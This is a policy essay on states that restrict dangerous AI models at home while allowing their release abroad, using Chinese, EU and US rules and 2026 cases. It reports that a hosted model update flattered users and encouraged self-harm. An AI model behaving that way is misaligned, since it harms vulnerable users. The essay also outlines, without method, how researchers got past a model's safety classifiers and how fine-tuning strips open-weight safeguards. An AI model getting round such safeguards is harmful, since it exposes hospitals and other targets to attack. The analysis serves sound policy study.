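# Asymmetric AI release policies: restricting a dangerous model at home while tolerating its export

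## What an asymmetric release policy is

Under an asymmetric release policy, a state restricts an AI model or capability at home because it is dangerous, but permits or encourages its release abroad. For example, a government might forbid companies to offer its own public a model that can break into computer networks, but allow the developer to supply the same model to customers in other countries or post it online as a free download. Countries have long exported some physical products that they ban at home. With AI, the form of release matters a great deal because a developer can withdraw some kinds of release but not others.

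### Forms of release

Training a model produces its weights, a long list of numbers that determine how the model responds to an input. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them. Producing the weights of a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), but copying them costs almost nothing. Anyone with a copy and the hardware to run it can use the model.

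Under hosted access, the developer keeps the weights on servers it controls. People use the model through an app, a website or a programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. The developer can monitor those requests, close an account or turn the whole service off. In an open-weight release, the developer gives up that control by publishing the weights, which anybody can then download, run and modify. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that most "open" developers hold back the training data or much of the code, though people often call their models open source. The missing parts matter less for questions of danger, since the weights are what a user needs to repurpose the model.

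Open release also does a lot of good, so a state that allows it is not necessarily being careless. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes, among other benefits, that researchers can examine the model directly, organisations can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and defenders can run the model on their own networks.

Developers use safeguards to prevent users from accessing a model's dangerous capabilities. Some safeguards are part of training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Others are filters outside the model that check its inputs and outputs. Fable 5, a hosted model from the American company Anthropic, has both. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for signs of a cyberattack in each exchange and block the reply. Anthropic set them to trigger on many requests that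 are probably harmless, so that a user who gets slightly past the filter is still some distance from anything dangerous. When researchers found a way around the filters in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases.

There is no such second chance with open weights, because users who run the model on their own machines can leave out the filters. They can also fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples) until it stops refusing. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable safeguards. They think enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make the process laborious.

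The developer also can't take back a model once its weights are published. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It can't do the same for gpt-oss-120b, because it published the weights, and users were downloading them more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Microsoft researchers released WizardLM 2 in 2024 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. But 404 Media reported in *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* that several people had already downloaded the weights and uploaded them elsewhere.

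Removal from the main hosting sites still limits the harm by putting off many casual users, and the largest models take serious hardware and skill to run or retrain. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of the most capable open-weight models to come mostly from well-resourced actors.

### Four combinations of home and foreign rules

A state can restrict a model or leave it free, and it can choose separately for home and abroad. "Restricted" here covers anything from an outright ban to access for a small circle of approved users. "Free" means that people can get the model without the state's approval.

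| | Restricted abroad | Free abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted at home | General restriction. Example: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in June 2026, at first open only to vetted partners at the US government's request | Asymmetric release policy |
| Free at home | Ordinary export control. Examples: US encryption rules of the 1990s; the US rule of January 2025 on closed model weights | General release. Example: gpt-oss-120b |

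Export control is the familiar way of treating home and foreign users differently. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) describe how it came to be applied to AI. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, then largely gave up by 2000, after the knowledge had spread through academic papers and open-source software. In January 2025 the Biden administration put export controls on the unpublished weights of the most advanced models, those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations. The Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect.

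In both cases the government was content for Americans to have the technology but worried about foreigners having it. Under an asymmetric release policy, by contrast, the state thinks the model is too dangerous to circulate among its own people but still lets foreigners have it.

### Three conditions for a true case

Plenty of policies look like this from a distance. A true case meets three conditions:

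1. Same capability: people abroad can get what the state restricts at home.
2. Danger: the state restricts the model at home because it could do serious harm.
3. Power: the state could stop the foreign release and does not.

Model names are a poor guide to whether two releases have the same capabilities. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards and is for general use, while Mythos has fewer and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. If a state barred Mythos at home but let Anthropic sell hosted access to Fable abroad, the capability condition would fail because foreign users would get the more restricted product. If Anthropic instead published Fable's weights, users could remove the safeguards, and the difference between the two would mostly disappear. Hosted models should therefore be compared by what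 users can get from them despite the provider's safeguards, and open-weight models by what they can do with the safeguards removed.

Removing dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it, is one kind of safeguard that might still work after a model is published. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which this sharply reduced a model's knowledge of topics relevant to biological weapons, though one attempt on gpt-oss did not work. They leave open whether it can work for hacking, where attack and defence skills overlap closely. An export version that really lacked the dangerous knowledge would not have the same capability as the original, so a state that allowed only that version abroad would not have an asymmetric policy.

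A policy meets the danger condition only if the state restricts the model at home because of the danger it poses. States also restrict AI products to protect copyright, privacy or local firms, and allowing the export of those products may be unfair or hypocritical without exposing foreigners to a hazard. When a state has several motives, a reasonable test is whether it would keep the restriction if the danger were its only reason.

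The power condition excludes states that could not act. For example, a government has not adopted a release policy if its developer's weights were stolen. For open weights, the condition depends on what the state could have done before publication. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that US export rules make an exception for software already in wide circulation, and nobody can collect the copies in any case.

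### From silence to promotion

States that meet the power condition can still differ a good deal in their posture towards the foreign release.

The weakest posture is silence, where the law governs the home market and does not mention releases abroad. This often results from a territorial scope clause, which sets where a law applies and to whom. Silence leaves the foreign release lawful, but it is weak evidence of a policy because the drafters may never have considered exports.

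Knowing tolerance is a stronger claim and needs stronger evidence. Silence becomes tolerance only when officials know that a developer is releasing abroad what they restrict at home, have a usable way to stop it, and don't use it. Permission goes further, because an authority has reviewed the release, or at least had the chance to, and has granted a licence, exemption or other approval. Promotion means that the state actively supports the release, for example through subsidies or diplomacy.

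A policy of promoting models abroad is asymmetric only if it also restricts them at home. In mid-2025 Özcan and colleagues saw signs of growing support in Washington for American leadership in open-weight AI, but found no enforceable US framework governing the development or deployment of such models. A policy that promotes models abroad and leaves them unrestricted at home belongs in the general-release cell of the table.

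### The American order of June 2026

The best-known recent case of a government intervening in a model's release has several features of an asymmetric release policy, including a model with alarming abilities and different rules for citizens and foreigners. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. The government then learned that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable's safeguards and prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

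The seriousness of the bypass is disputed. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that it enabled a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic calls the technique narrow and the vulnerabilities minor and already known. The company later reported that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

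On the evening of June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the company now needed a licence to export or transfer either model to a foreign person anywhere in the world. This included foreigners in the United States, among them Anthropic's own foreign employees, because American law can treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the country as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). US citizens and permanent residents could lawfully have kept using the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

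On June 26 the department began easing the restrictions by exempting a list of trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list covered over 100 US companies and federal agencies. The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

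This case's place in the table depends on whether one goes by the order's text or its effect. The text set an export control that restricted the models only for foreigners, but the effect was a general restriction that lasted nearly three weeks. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials intended the general restriction. According to the article, they had already tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, and then used export law knowing that the company could comply only by withdrawing the models altogether. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026), which is compatible with either reading.

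Either way, the order fails the power condition because the government stopped the foreign release. On the literal reading, it also fails the danger condition because it placed no restriction on American citizens that danger could explain.

The episode is some evidence of what a state *could* do, which is half of the power condition. A single letter, sent without the review by other departments that an export licence normally gets, removed a widely used hosted model within hours. It is doubtful that the law reaches that far. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had consistently not treated remote use of cloud software as an export, and an Anthropic customer went to court to have the order set aside. Rozenshtein, however, considers weights the cleanest fit for export control, since they are the technology itself. If that is right, the American government's legal footing is firmest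 over the unpublished weights of a closed model, and it loses most of its control once the developer has posted them.

### A ban on political content

A hypothetical state bans a model at home because it jokes about the president and answers questions about a massacre the government denies. The state lets the developer publish the weights abroad, and its trade ministry even helps advertise them. The model has the same capability on both sides of the border, and the state promotes its export even though it could stop the release at any time.

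The case does not meet the danger condition, because what the government fears is its own citizens reading the answers. A reader in another country who gets the same answers is not exposed to a hazard that the state protects its own people from, and may well be better informed.

A real government would probably be less frank about its ban, and might call the jokes a threat to national security. The tests that reviewers run are therefore a better guide than the stated reason to whether a ban is about content or danger. A review is about content if it checks answers against a list of forbidden topics, and about danger if it measures whether the model can write working exploits or help someone grow a pathogen. Actual regimes can include some of each. Özcan and colleagues read China's 2023 measures on generative AI as concerned mainly with content control, intellectual property and user rights,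 and less with problems specific to advanced models.

The invented state's policy could also become asymmetric without any change to its law. Suppose its testers discover that the banned model can break into hospital networks, and officials decide that this alone would justify keeping the ban. If they then let the developer publish the model's next version abroad, with the same ability, all three conditions hold.

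## AI laws that stop at the border

A state can end up with different rules for home and foreign users without anyone choosing that outcome. Most laws have a territorial scope clause, which legislators usually write with their own public in mind. A company that offers a restricted AI product only abroad may then have no obligations under the law that restricts it. China's rules on generative AI work this way, as does the European Union's AI Act, although the European Parliament noticed the gap in the Act and tried to close it.

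### China's rules for public services

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) cover chatbots, image generators and similar products. Seven government bodies, led by the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issued them in July 2023, and they took effect on August 15. Article 2 applies them to anyone who uses generative AI to provide services "to the public in the [mainland] PRC". It exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology but have not offered it to the mainland public. Both passages use the phrase 境内公众, "the public within the borders", in the official Chinese text, the CAC's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023). Whether the measures apply therefore depends on where the users are, not where the company has its offices or engineers.

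A provider that serves the mainland public has to:

- uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and keep out prohibited content, which ranges from incitement to subversion or separatism to terrorism, obscenity and false information (Article 4);
- take steps against discrimination and respect other people's privacy, reputation and physical and psychological well-being (Article 4);
- train on data and models from lawful sources, and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information (Article 7);
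- sign agreements with registered users, keep their inputs confidential, and act to prevent minors from becoming over-reliant on the service or addicted to it (Articles 9 to 11);
- label generated images and video, and run a complaints channel (Articles 12 and 15);
- stop illegal output on discovering it, correct the model, report the matter to the authorities, and act against users who break the law with the service (Article 14);
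- carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator, if the service could sway public opinion or mobilise people (Article 17);
- explain its training data and algorithms to inspectors (Article 19).

Regulators can respond to violations with warnings, public criticism, correction orders and, in serious cases, suspension of the service. A company's 2026 listing document on the Hong Kong stock exchange describes these penalties as current.

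A national standard has since filled in technical detail. *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), from China's State Administration for Market Regulation, came into force on November 1, 2025. It covers training data, models and safety measures, and has an annex of assessment methods. According to the translators' note in *Cybersecurity Technology*, the English version from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, it is doubtful how far regulators can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly. China's domestic rules may therefore be looser in practice than on paper.

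Suppose a company in Hangzhou builds a chatbot and offers it only in Brazil. None of the requirements listed above apply to it, so it doesn't need to file its algorithm or assess the chatbot's security. If the chatbot starts giving Brazilian teenagers dangerous advice, the Interim Measures don't require the company to correct it. Other Chinese laws, such as those on data security, may still apply to the company, and so may Brazilian law.

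This freedom for exporters looks unintended. An April 2023 draft had required companies to submit security assessments before launching products to the public. Reuters' *China publishes interim rules on generative AI* reported that the final rules would apply only to services offered to the public, as regulators sought to support the technology's development. The law firm Han Kun (2023) stressed that the scope clause leaves out research and internal applications. The drafters apparently wanted to exempt laboratories and in-house tools, but because they did so by limiting the rules to services for the mainland public, they also exempted any product that only foreigners can use.

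Article 20 of China's interim measures on generative AI lets the internet regulator have other agencies take "technical measures" against a service from outside the mainland that breaks the rules. A foreign company with users in China can therefore have its service blocked for breaking rules that don't apply to a Chinese company whose users are all abroad.

### Talkie and Xingye

Some developers run separate products for home and foreign users. MiniMax, a Chinese company that builds its own AI models, has two entertainment apps in which people talk to virtual characters. Its draft listing document of December 2025 describes Talkie as "for international markets" and Xingye as "for Chinese domestic market". MiniMax launched Talkie in June 2023, before the Interim Measures took effect, and Xingye in September, just after. For the first nine months of 2025, it reports combined figures of about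 20 million monthly active users and $18.75 million in revenue, a little over a third of the company's total revenue.

Xingye falls under the Interim Measures. Talkie doesn't, though this is an inference from Article 2, and MiniMax's own documents are vague on the point. In the risk factors it filed with HKEX, the company reports advice from its Chinese lawyers that the Measures are among the laws binding "we and our PRC operations", which doesn't separate the two apps. Article 2 opens by limiting the Measures to services for the mainland public, and Talkie isn't such a service. The article also exempts companies that have not served that public. On a strict reading, MiniMax doesn't qualify because it has served them through Xingye, but Talkie doesn't need the exemption.

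| Subject | Xingye, in mainland China | Talkie, abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Political and other prohibited content | Article 4 of the Measures | Local law and app-store rules |
| Over-reliance and addiction among minors | Article 10 requires preventive measures | No duty under the Measures |
| Review by Chinese regulators | Security assessment and algorithm filing, if the app could sway opinion | No duty under the Measures |
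| Illegal output | Stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities | Local law and app-store rules |

For apps like these, the duty towards minors probably matters most to users' safety. MiniMax warns investors that people may accuse AI products of creating "undue emotional dependence, particularly among minors". Its Shanghai company helped draft Chinese guidelines on the subject, the industry association CSAC's *Cybersecurity technology — Guidelines for providing generative artificial intelligence services to minors* (2025), which came into force in December 2025. But under Chinese law, the Interim Measures leave MiniMax free to decide how much to protect a child in Ohio who uses Talkie.

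The child in Ohio may be no worse off, because MiniMax may well use similar safeguards in both apps. Others can also put pressure on MiniMax, including app stores, though they have no comparable control over open weights. In December 2024 Apple removed a version of Talkie from its App Store in some countries for about two months. MiniMax reports that Apple gave no reason and that, to its knowledge, the app was neither defective nor illegal. Average daily downloads fell by about 16,800, and MiniMax changed the app's features, partly to improve "risk management", before the app returned.

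### What the EU bans, and where

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, regulates AI mainly as a product. Most of its rules set conditions for selling or using a system, but Article 5 prohibits some practices because of the harm they do. Its original list, in force since February 2025, covers:

- manipulating people through subliminal or deceptive techniques, in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm;
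- exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic circumstances, with the same kind of result;
- social scoring, where a rating of someone's behaviour or character leads to unjustified or unrelated disadvantages;
- predicting that a person will commit a crime purely from profiling or personality traits;
- building facial recognition databases by scraping face images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras;
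- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- using biometric data to infer such things as a person's race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation;
- live facial recognition and other real-time biometric identification by police in public places, with exceptions such as the search for missing people.

A company can break Article 5 only if the Act applies to it. Under Article 2, the Act covers companies that put AI systems on the EU market, wherever those companies are based. It also covers "deployers", the organisations that use a system, if they are in the EU, and foreign providers and deployers if the system's output is used there.

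A company in Lyon could sell a social scoring system to a government outside the EU for use on that government's own residents. Article 5 wouldn't prevent the sale, because the system would never enter the EU market, the deployer would be a foreign government, and the scores would stay abroad. Selling the same system to a French city for the same purpose would be illegal. Article 5 could apply if the company ran the system from Lyon on the foreign government's behalf, because the company might then count as a deployer located in the EU. It would also apply if a bank in Frankfurt started using the scores.

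The Commission's original proposal included the rule about output, both to prevent companies from getting round the Act and to protect people "located in the Union". The rule is much like Article 20 of China's Interim Measures. Both laws cover actions abroad that affect people at home, but neither gives people abroad the same protection.

### The export ban that Parliament proposed

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to change this. Its amendments, published in the EU's legal database, EUR-Lex, would have extended Article 2 to providers that put Article 5 systems on the market or into service outside the Union, if the provider or distributor was located inside it. Parliament also added to a recital (a passage explaining a law's purpose) an argument that the EU could be "true to its fundamental values" only if it treated these systems as unacceptable everywhere, and that it should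 therefore prohibit their export.

According to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, members adopted the amendments by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. The vote covered the whole package, so it's weak evidence of how many members cared about exports.

The proposal covered only Article 5 systems, so a company could still have exported a "high-risk" system, such as one that screens job applicants, without the checks required for sale in the EU. It also might not have stopped free downloads. Under another of Parliament's recitals, making free and open-source AI components available on open repositories should not count as placing them on the market. A developer who posted the core of a banned system online, without selling anything, could have argued that the export clause didn't apply.

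Parliament then had to agree a final text with the Council, which represents the member states' governments. The negotiators started from the Commission's proposal, Parliament's amendments and a Council position from December 2022, which Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) set side by side. The Act that became law in 2024 contains neither the export clause nor an equivalent. The talks were private, so it is hard to know whether governments objected to the clause in principle or Parliament traded it for something else. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the Act was mostly about delaying the rules for high-risk systems and making compliance easier, and would not have restored the clause.

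### The charge of a double standard

Amnesty International objected as soon as the negotiators announced their deal in December 2023. It argued that European companies could keep profiting abroad from technologies that the EU recognised as violating human rights, and called this a double standard. The advocacy groups European Digital Rights (EDRi) and AlgorithmWatch made a similar complaint.

The charge has force because the EU's reason for the bans applies abroad too, unlike reasons such as a local climate or an unusual electrical grid. The EU bans social scoring because it harms the people being scored, and it does the same harm in any country. Parliament used this argument too, in a recital that referred to the harm these systems do to fundamental rights.

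One reply is that the AI Act regulates a market. The EU wrote it to give companies one set of rules for selling AI across the member states. Other countries are entitled to make rules for their own markets, and may not welcome Brussels deciding what their hospitals or police can buy. Product law does normally work this way, which explains why the Commission's proposal had no export clause. The argument is less convincing as a reason to leave one out, since Parliament drafted one for the same Act. The argument also assumes that the importing state will protect its people, but that state is often the customer for social scoring or live facial recognition, and the people at risk may have no say in the purchase.

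Defenders of the Act can also point out that exports are covered separately by the EU's dual-use regulation, which requires companies to get licences to export certain surveillance technology. But a licensing authority can approve such a sale, while no authority can permit a European employer to read its workers' emotions for productivity. The dual-use rules are also poorly suited to some of what Article 5 covers, such as a toy that manipulates children.

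A more practical difficulty is that Article 5 mostly bans uses, and the same software can have legal and illegal ones. Emotion-recognition software is illegal in a European office if it monitors morale, but may be legal if it detects tired pilots. An exporter would have to find out what each foreign customer planned to do with it, and somebody would have to check. Exports of live facial recognition would be even harder to control. Parliament wanted to ban it in public places altogether, which would have made an export ban fairly simple, but the final Act lets police use it for some purposes, so the EU would have had to decide whether a foreign police force was using it within similar limits. These difficulties don't excuse selling a system built specifically for social scoring, but a workable ban would probably cover less than Parliament's wording suggests.

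### How close the two laws come

For a narrow group of products, the EU comes close to meeting the three conditions for an asymmetric release policy (same capability, danger and power). If the company in Lyon sells abroad exactly what it may not sell at home, the capability is the same. The EU bans the product at home because of the harm, and it has the power to ban the export because trade policy belongs to the Union. The EU's position is also harder to call mere silence than China's, because EU lawmakers dropped a proposed export clause. Calling it knowing tolerance would still require evidence about particular exports.

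But these products are very different from a model that can break into computer networks. Article 5 bans certain uses of AI, so a general-purpose model that could be used to score citizens can stay on sale in Europe. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models require developers of the most capable ones to assess and reduce serious risks. These rules are conditions for release rather than a ban, and they too apply to models on the EU market. A developer could avoid them by offering hosted access only outside Europe. This would be much harder with open weights, because a file that anyone can download is normally available in the EU as well.

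China's Interim Measures are further from the definition, mainly because of the danger condition. Most of their duties concern political content, data, copyright and users' rights. They require a security assessment only if a service could influence public opinion, so a model that could write malware but had no such influence would not need one. The rules on minors and on physical and psychological well-being do address real hazards, so Xingye and Talkie would be a small-scale example if Talkie lacked a protection that MiniMax had to put in Xingye. Both apps run on MiniMax's models, but it is not known whether they have the same safeguards.

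The power condition is easier to meet. MiniMax and its competitors have staff and offices in mainland China. The Measures do not currently address their foreign services, but the government could bring those services under the Measures by rewriting Article 2.

They also fit open weights poorly, even inside China. Their duties fall on whoever provides a service, and a developer that only posts weights online doesn't obviously provide one. A company that downloads the weights and builds a chatbot for the mainland public does provide a service, so it takes on all the duties. In October 2026 the Chinese government published a draft that deals with releasing open weights abroad.

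## China's rules for releasing open weights abroad

China keeps a Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, and in October 2026 two ministries proposed adding large AI models to it. Under their draft, a developer would need a licence to send such a model abroad, but would get one automatically for publishing the weights. Giving the same weights to a single foreign customer would generally require an ordinary licence, which officials can refuse. The draft would therefore put the fewest restrictions on the one kind of release that nobody can undo. It is not an asymmetric release policy, however, because it would not restrict the models at home.

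### Talks with the AI companies

In July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese officials were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced AI models and had discussed the idea with large technology companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai). Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies* says the limits could apply to closed models, open weights and unreleased models. According to Cheung and Wang's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (2026), officials at the meetings also suggested treating the leaking or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. Later in July the Financial Times reported that the Ministry of Commerce was consulting companies about training data and chip designs too, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data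 and Chip Technology* (2026).

Hacking seems to have been a large part of the worry. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from an American think tank, describes growing concern in Beijing about the cyber capabilities of Chinese AI and compares the plan to the US order against Anthropic's models in June. That order may not have prompted the plan, because officials began preparing the October draft in the first half of the year, according to Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a post by a commentary account that the state broadcaster CCTV runs.

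Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on July 16 and posted the full weights on July 27, a day early, while officials were discussing whether to restrict models like it. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who now works at OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed the release. Leaders of Chinese labs at that month's World AI Conference in Shanghai reported no government pressure to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, but they may not have wanted to complain at a conference where Xi Jinping had just praised open source.

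### Proposals for tiered control

Chinese legal scholars had already suggested what the limits might look like. In May the Intellectual Property Court of the Supreme People's Court convened a roundtable at which Chen Bing, of Nankai University, proposed sorting open-source AI into three tiers:

- for basic and general-purpose technology, the developer would only file with a regulator;
- strategic and frontier technology would face real export controls and a security assessment;
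- developers would in principle not open-source core technology that bears on national security, or would do so only within a strictly controlled scope.

Huang Li, another scholar whom Cheung and Wang cite, proposes a "negative list" of models whose weights nobody may publish. A model would go on the list if its weights could help someone learn to synthesise components of biological or chemical weapons, or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. The second criterion would be very strict if taken literally, since any good coding model can find flaws in code.

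Neither proposal is asymmetric, because Chen's top tier and Huang's list would both keep weights from the general public in China as well as abroad. Cheung and Wang expect the most sensitive models to stay inside the country, which would be ordinary export control. When they wrote in August, scholars and state media were still only discussing tiered control, though Yuyuan Tantian had already explained it to a national audience.

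### Z.ai delays GLM-5.3

On August 14 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a coding model that the company said came close to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 at finding software vulnerabilities. Z.ai said it would publish the model in about two weeks, after completing security assessments and strengthening its safeguards. Until then, selected partners would get access in controlled environments. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, said he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly giving safety as its reason for delaying open weights (Baptista and Chen, Reuters).

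Z.ai also planned to reserve the model's most sensitive cybersecurity functions for verified users through a "trusted access" programme. This can work while Z.ai hosts the model and can check who is using it, but probably not once the weights are public. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai acknowledged it can't control how people modify or use the model after that. The delay was therefore probably most useful for giving defenders time to find and fix flaws using the model before everyone else had it.

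Z.ai presented the delay as its own decision, and the delay applied equally to foreigners and the public in China. A senior engineer at the company told Cheung and Wang in July that publishing the weights of the largest models adds little risk. The engineer argued that few people have the computing power to run them at a scale that would threaten China's national security, and that the United States, which has that power, already has stronger models.

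That may be true of China's national security, but it may not be true of a hospital or a small government elsewhere, because attacking them doesn't take a superpower's resources. In the same week as the GLM-5.3 announcement, researchers at the company Dream reported that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government, although it isn't clear whether the agents ran on Chinese models.

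### What Announcement 48 would control

The Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published their draft on October 16 as Announcement 48. It would add 40 technologies to the catalogue: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. A commerce ministry spokesperson said that 14 of the 40 would be prohibited for export and 26 restricted. Companies need a licence to export a restricted technology.

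The AI entries that the spokesperson and Yuyuan Tantian describe include:

| Proposed status | Technology |
|---|---|
| Prohibited | AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code |
| Prohibited | Large models trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive class in its data law |
| Prohibited | High-performance agents built specifically or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work |
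| Restricted | AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities |
| Restricted | Large models trained on "important data", whatever their size |
| Restricted | Other agents above a set level of performance |

Most of these entries protect Chinese secrets or Chinese technology, but the ministry justifies the one on malicious code by the harm that the technology could do. The spokesperson said that people could use it to attack critical infrastructure and government systems, and that in the wrong hands it could endanger both China's national security and "the common security of humanity". So the ministry, at least on paper, counts harm to foreigners as a reason for control.

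The draft also has numerical thresholds for large models. Yuyuan Tantian's post lists, as examples, more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training, more than 2 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and a capability among the top ten in the world. It doesn't explain how many of them a model must meet. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports simply that models above 2 trillion parameters would be restricted. Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion, would be restricted under that threshold if Moonshot had not already published it.

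These thresholds are at best rough guides to danger. A smaller model with a lot of extra training in hacking could fall below all of them, and the draft would then control it only if it counted as one of the listed cyber technologies. Under the top-ten criterion, the controls could also stop applying to a model just because ten better ones had appeared, even though it was no safer than before.

For a model on the restricted list, the treatment depends on how it reaches the foreign user:

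| Route abroad | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| API, app, website or online software service | Outside the rules |
| Lightweight version running on the user's own device | Outside the rules |
| Technology already public through open-sourcing or academic papers | Outside the rules |
| New open-source release | Automatic licence |
| Deployment on the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence available |
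| Other local deployment abroad | Ordinary licence |

The spokesperson said the main question is whether restricted technology leaves China. Foreigners can use a hosted model while its weights stay on a server in China, so the ministry does not consider hosted access an export. The US Commerce Department took the opposite view in June, when it applied export controls to remote use of Anthropic's models.

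The draft also offers automatic licences for several kinds of international work, including making chips abroad and joint research that uses foreign resources. Members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China founded with 28 other countries in July, would get further help with technology exports needed for their cooperation.

The draft is more lenient than Chen's proposal, which called for open-source frontier models to face both a security assessment and real export controls. The draft would put these models on the restricted list, but the spokesperson promised that an open-source release could "basically" go ahead as soon as the developer declared it. China's draft is still stricter than the Biden administration's January 2025 rule, which exempted published weights, because developers would at least have to apply before publishing.

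If the draft had been in force in August, GLM-5.3 would probably have counted as restricted, either for its size or for its ability to find vulnerabilities. Z.ai could have received its licence almost immediately, so its voluntary two-week wait would have been a longer check than the law required.

### Registration in the meantime

One part of the announcement took effect immediately. Since October 16, companies have had to register with the commerce ministry before they export any technology on the proposed list, and the rule includes exports that they had begun but not finished. It applies when a company:

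- transfers ownership of the technology abroad;
- licenses it for use abroad;
- comes under foreign ownership or control, if it owns the technology;
- receives a specific instruction from the ministry to register.

The company decides for itself whether its technology is on the list. It has to name the recipient and destination, describe the technology and its intended use, and estimate the price. These requirements suit a sale to a known customer much better than a free download, which has no particular recipient or destination.

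Yuyuan Tantian wrote on October 22 that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and had completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (Stan, 2026) translates the last part as having "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights", which suggests official approval. The Chinese sentence mentions registration but not approval, and the announcement sets no grounds on which the ministry could refuse to register an export. The post doesn't name the models, and neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions.

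The public comment period closed on November 15. No final version of the catalogue appears to have been published yet, and if none has, the registration rule still applies. According to Yuyuan Tantian, companies mainly wanted to know in October whether clearer practical guidance would follow.

### One customer or the whole world

Suppose a Chinese developer has an unpublished model with 3 trillion parameters, and a bank in Jakarta wants to run it on its own servers. Giving the weights to the bank privately counts as local deployment abroad, so the developer needs an ordinary licence. If the developer publishes the weights instead, it gets a licence automatically, and anyone can download them, including the bank and ransomware gangs.

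If the aim is to prevent misuse, this is backwards. The bank has a reputation to lose, and officials could ask what it wants the model for, but they can't ask anything about the people who will download a public file.

Yuyuan Tantian argues that openness helps safety. Testing a model takes far fewer resources than training one, so when the weights are public, researchers around the world can check the model and build safety tools for it. This is a good reason to allow open release, but it doesn't explain why officials should examine a model more closely when it goes to one bank than when it goes to everyone.

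The difference makes more sense if the ordinary licence is meant to protect valuable technology. A private deal can include things that a public download lacks, such as training methods, data or help from the developer's engineers, and it can give one foreign rival an advantage over others. The registration rules fit this explanation, since they also apply when a technology company comes under foreign control. So does Yuyuan Tantian's description of the system as a defence against sensitive technology leaving China disguised as business cooperation. A state can have good reasons to guard its industrial secrets, but rules designed for that purpose won't necessarily protect people abroad from misuse.

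On this reading, a developer that failed to get a licence for the bank could publish the model instead. Few would do so for one customer, because it would give away what they had hoped to sell. But a developer that already prefers open release would face a lighter check than one that wanted to limit who got the weights.

### Whether prohibited technology can be published

The automatic licence would be much more worrying if it covered the entry on malicious code. The spokesperson offered it for open-sourcing "AI technologies" and did not limit the offer to the restricted list.

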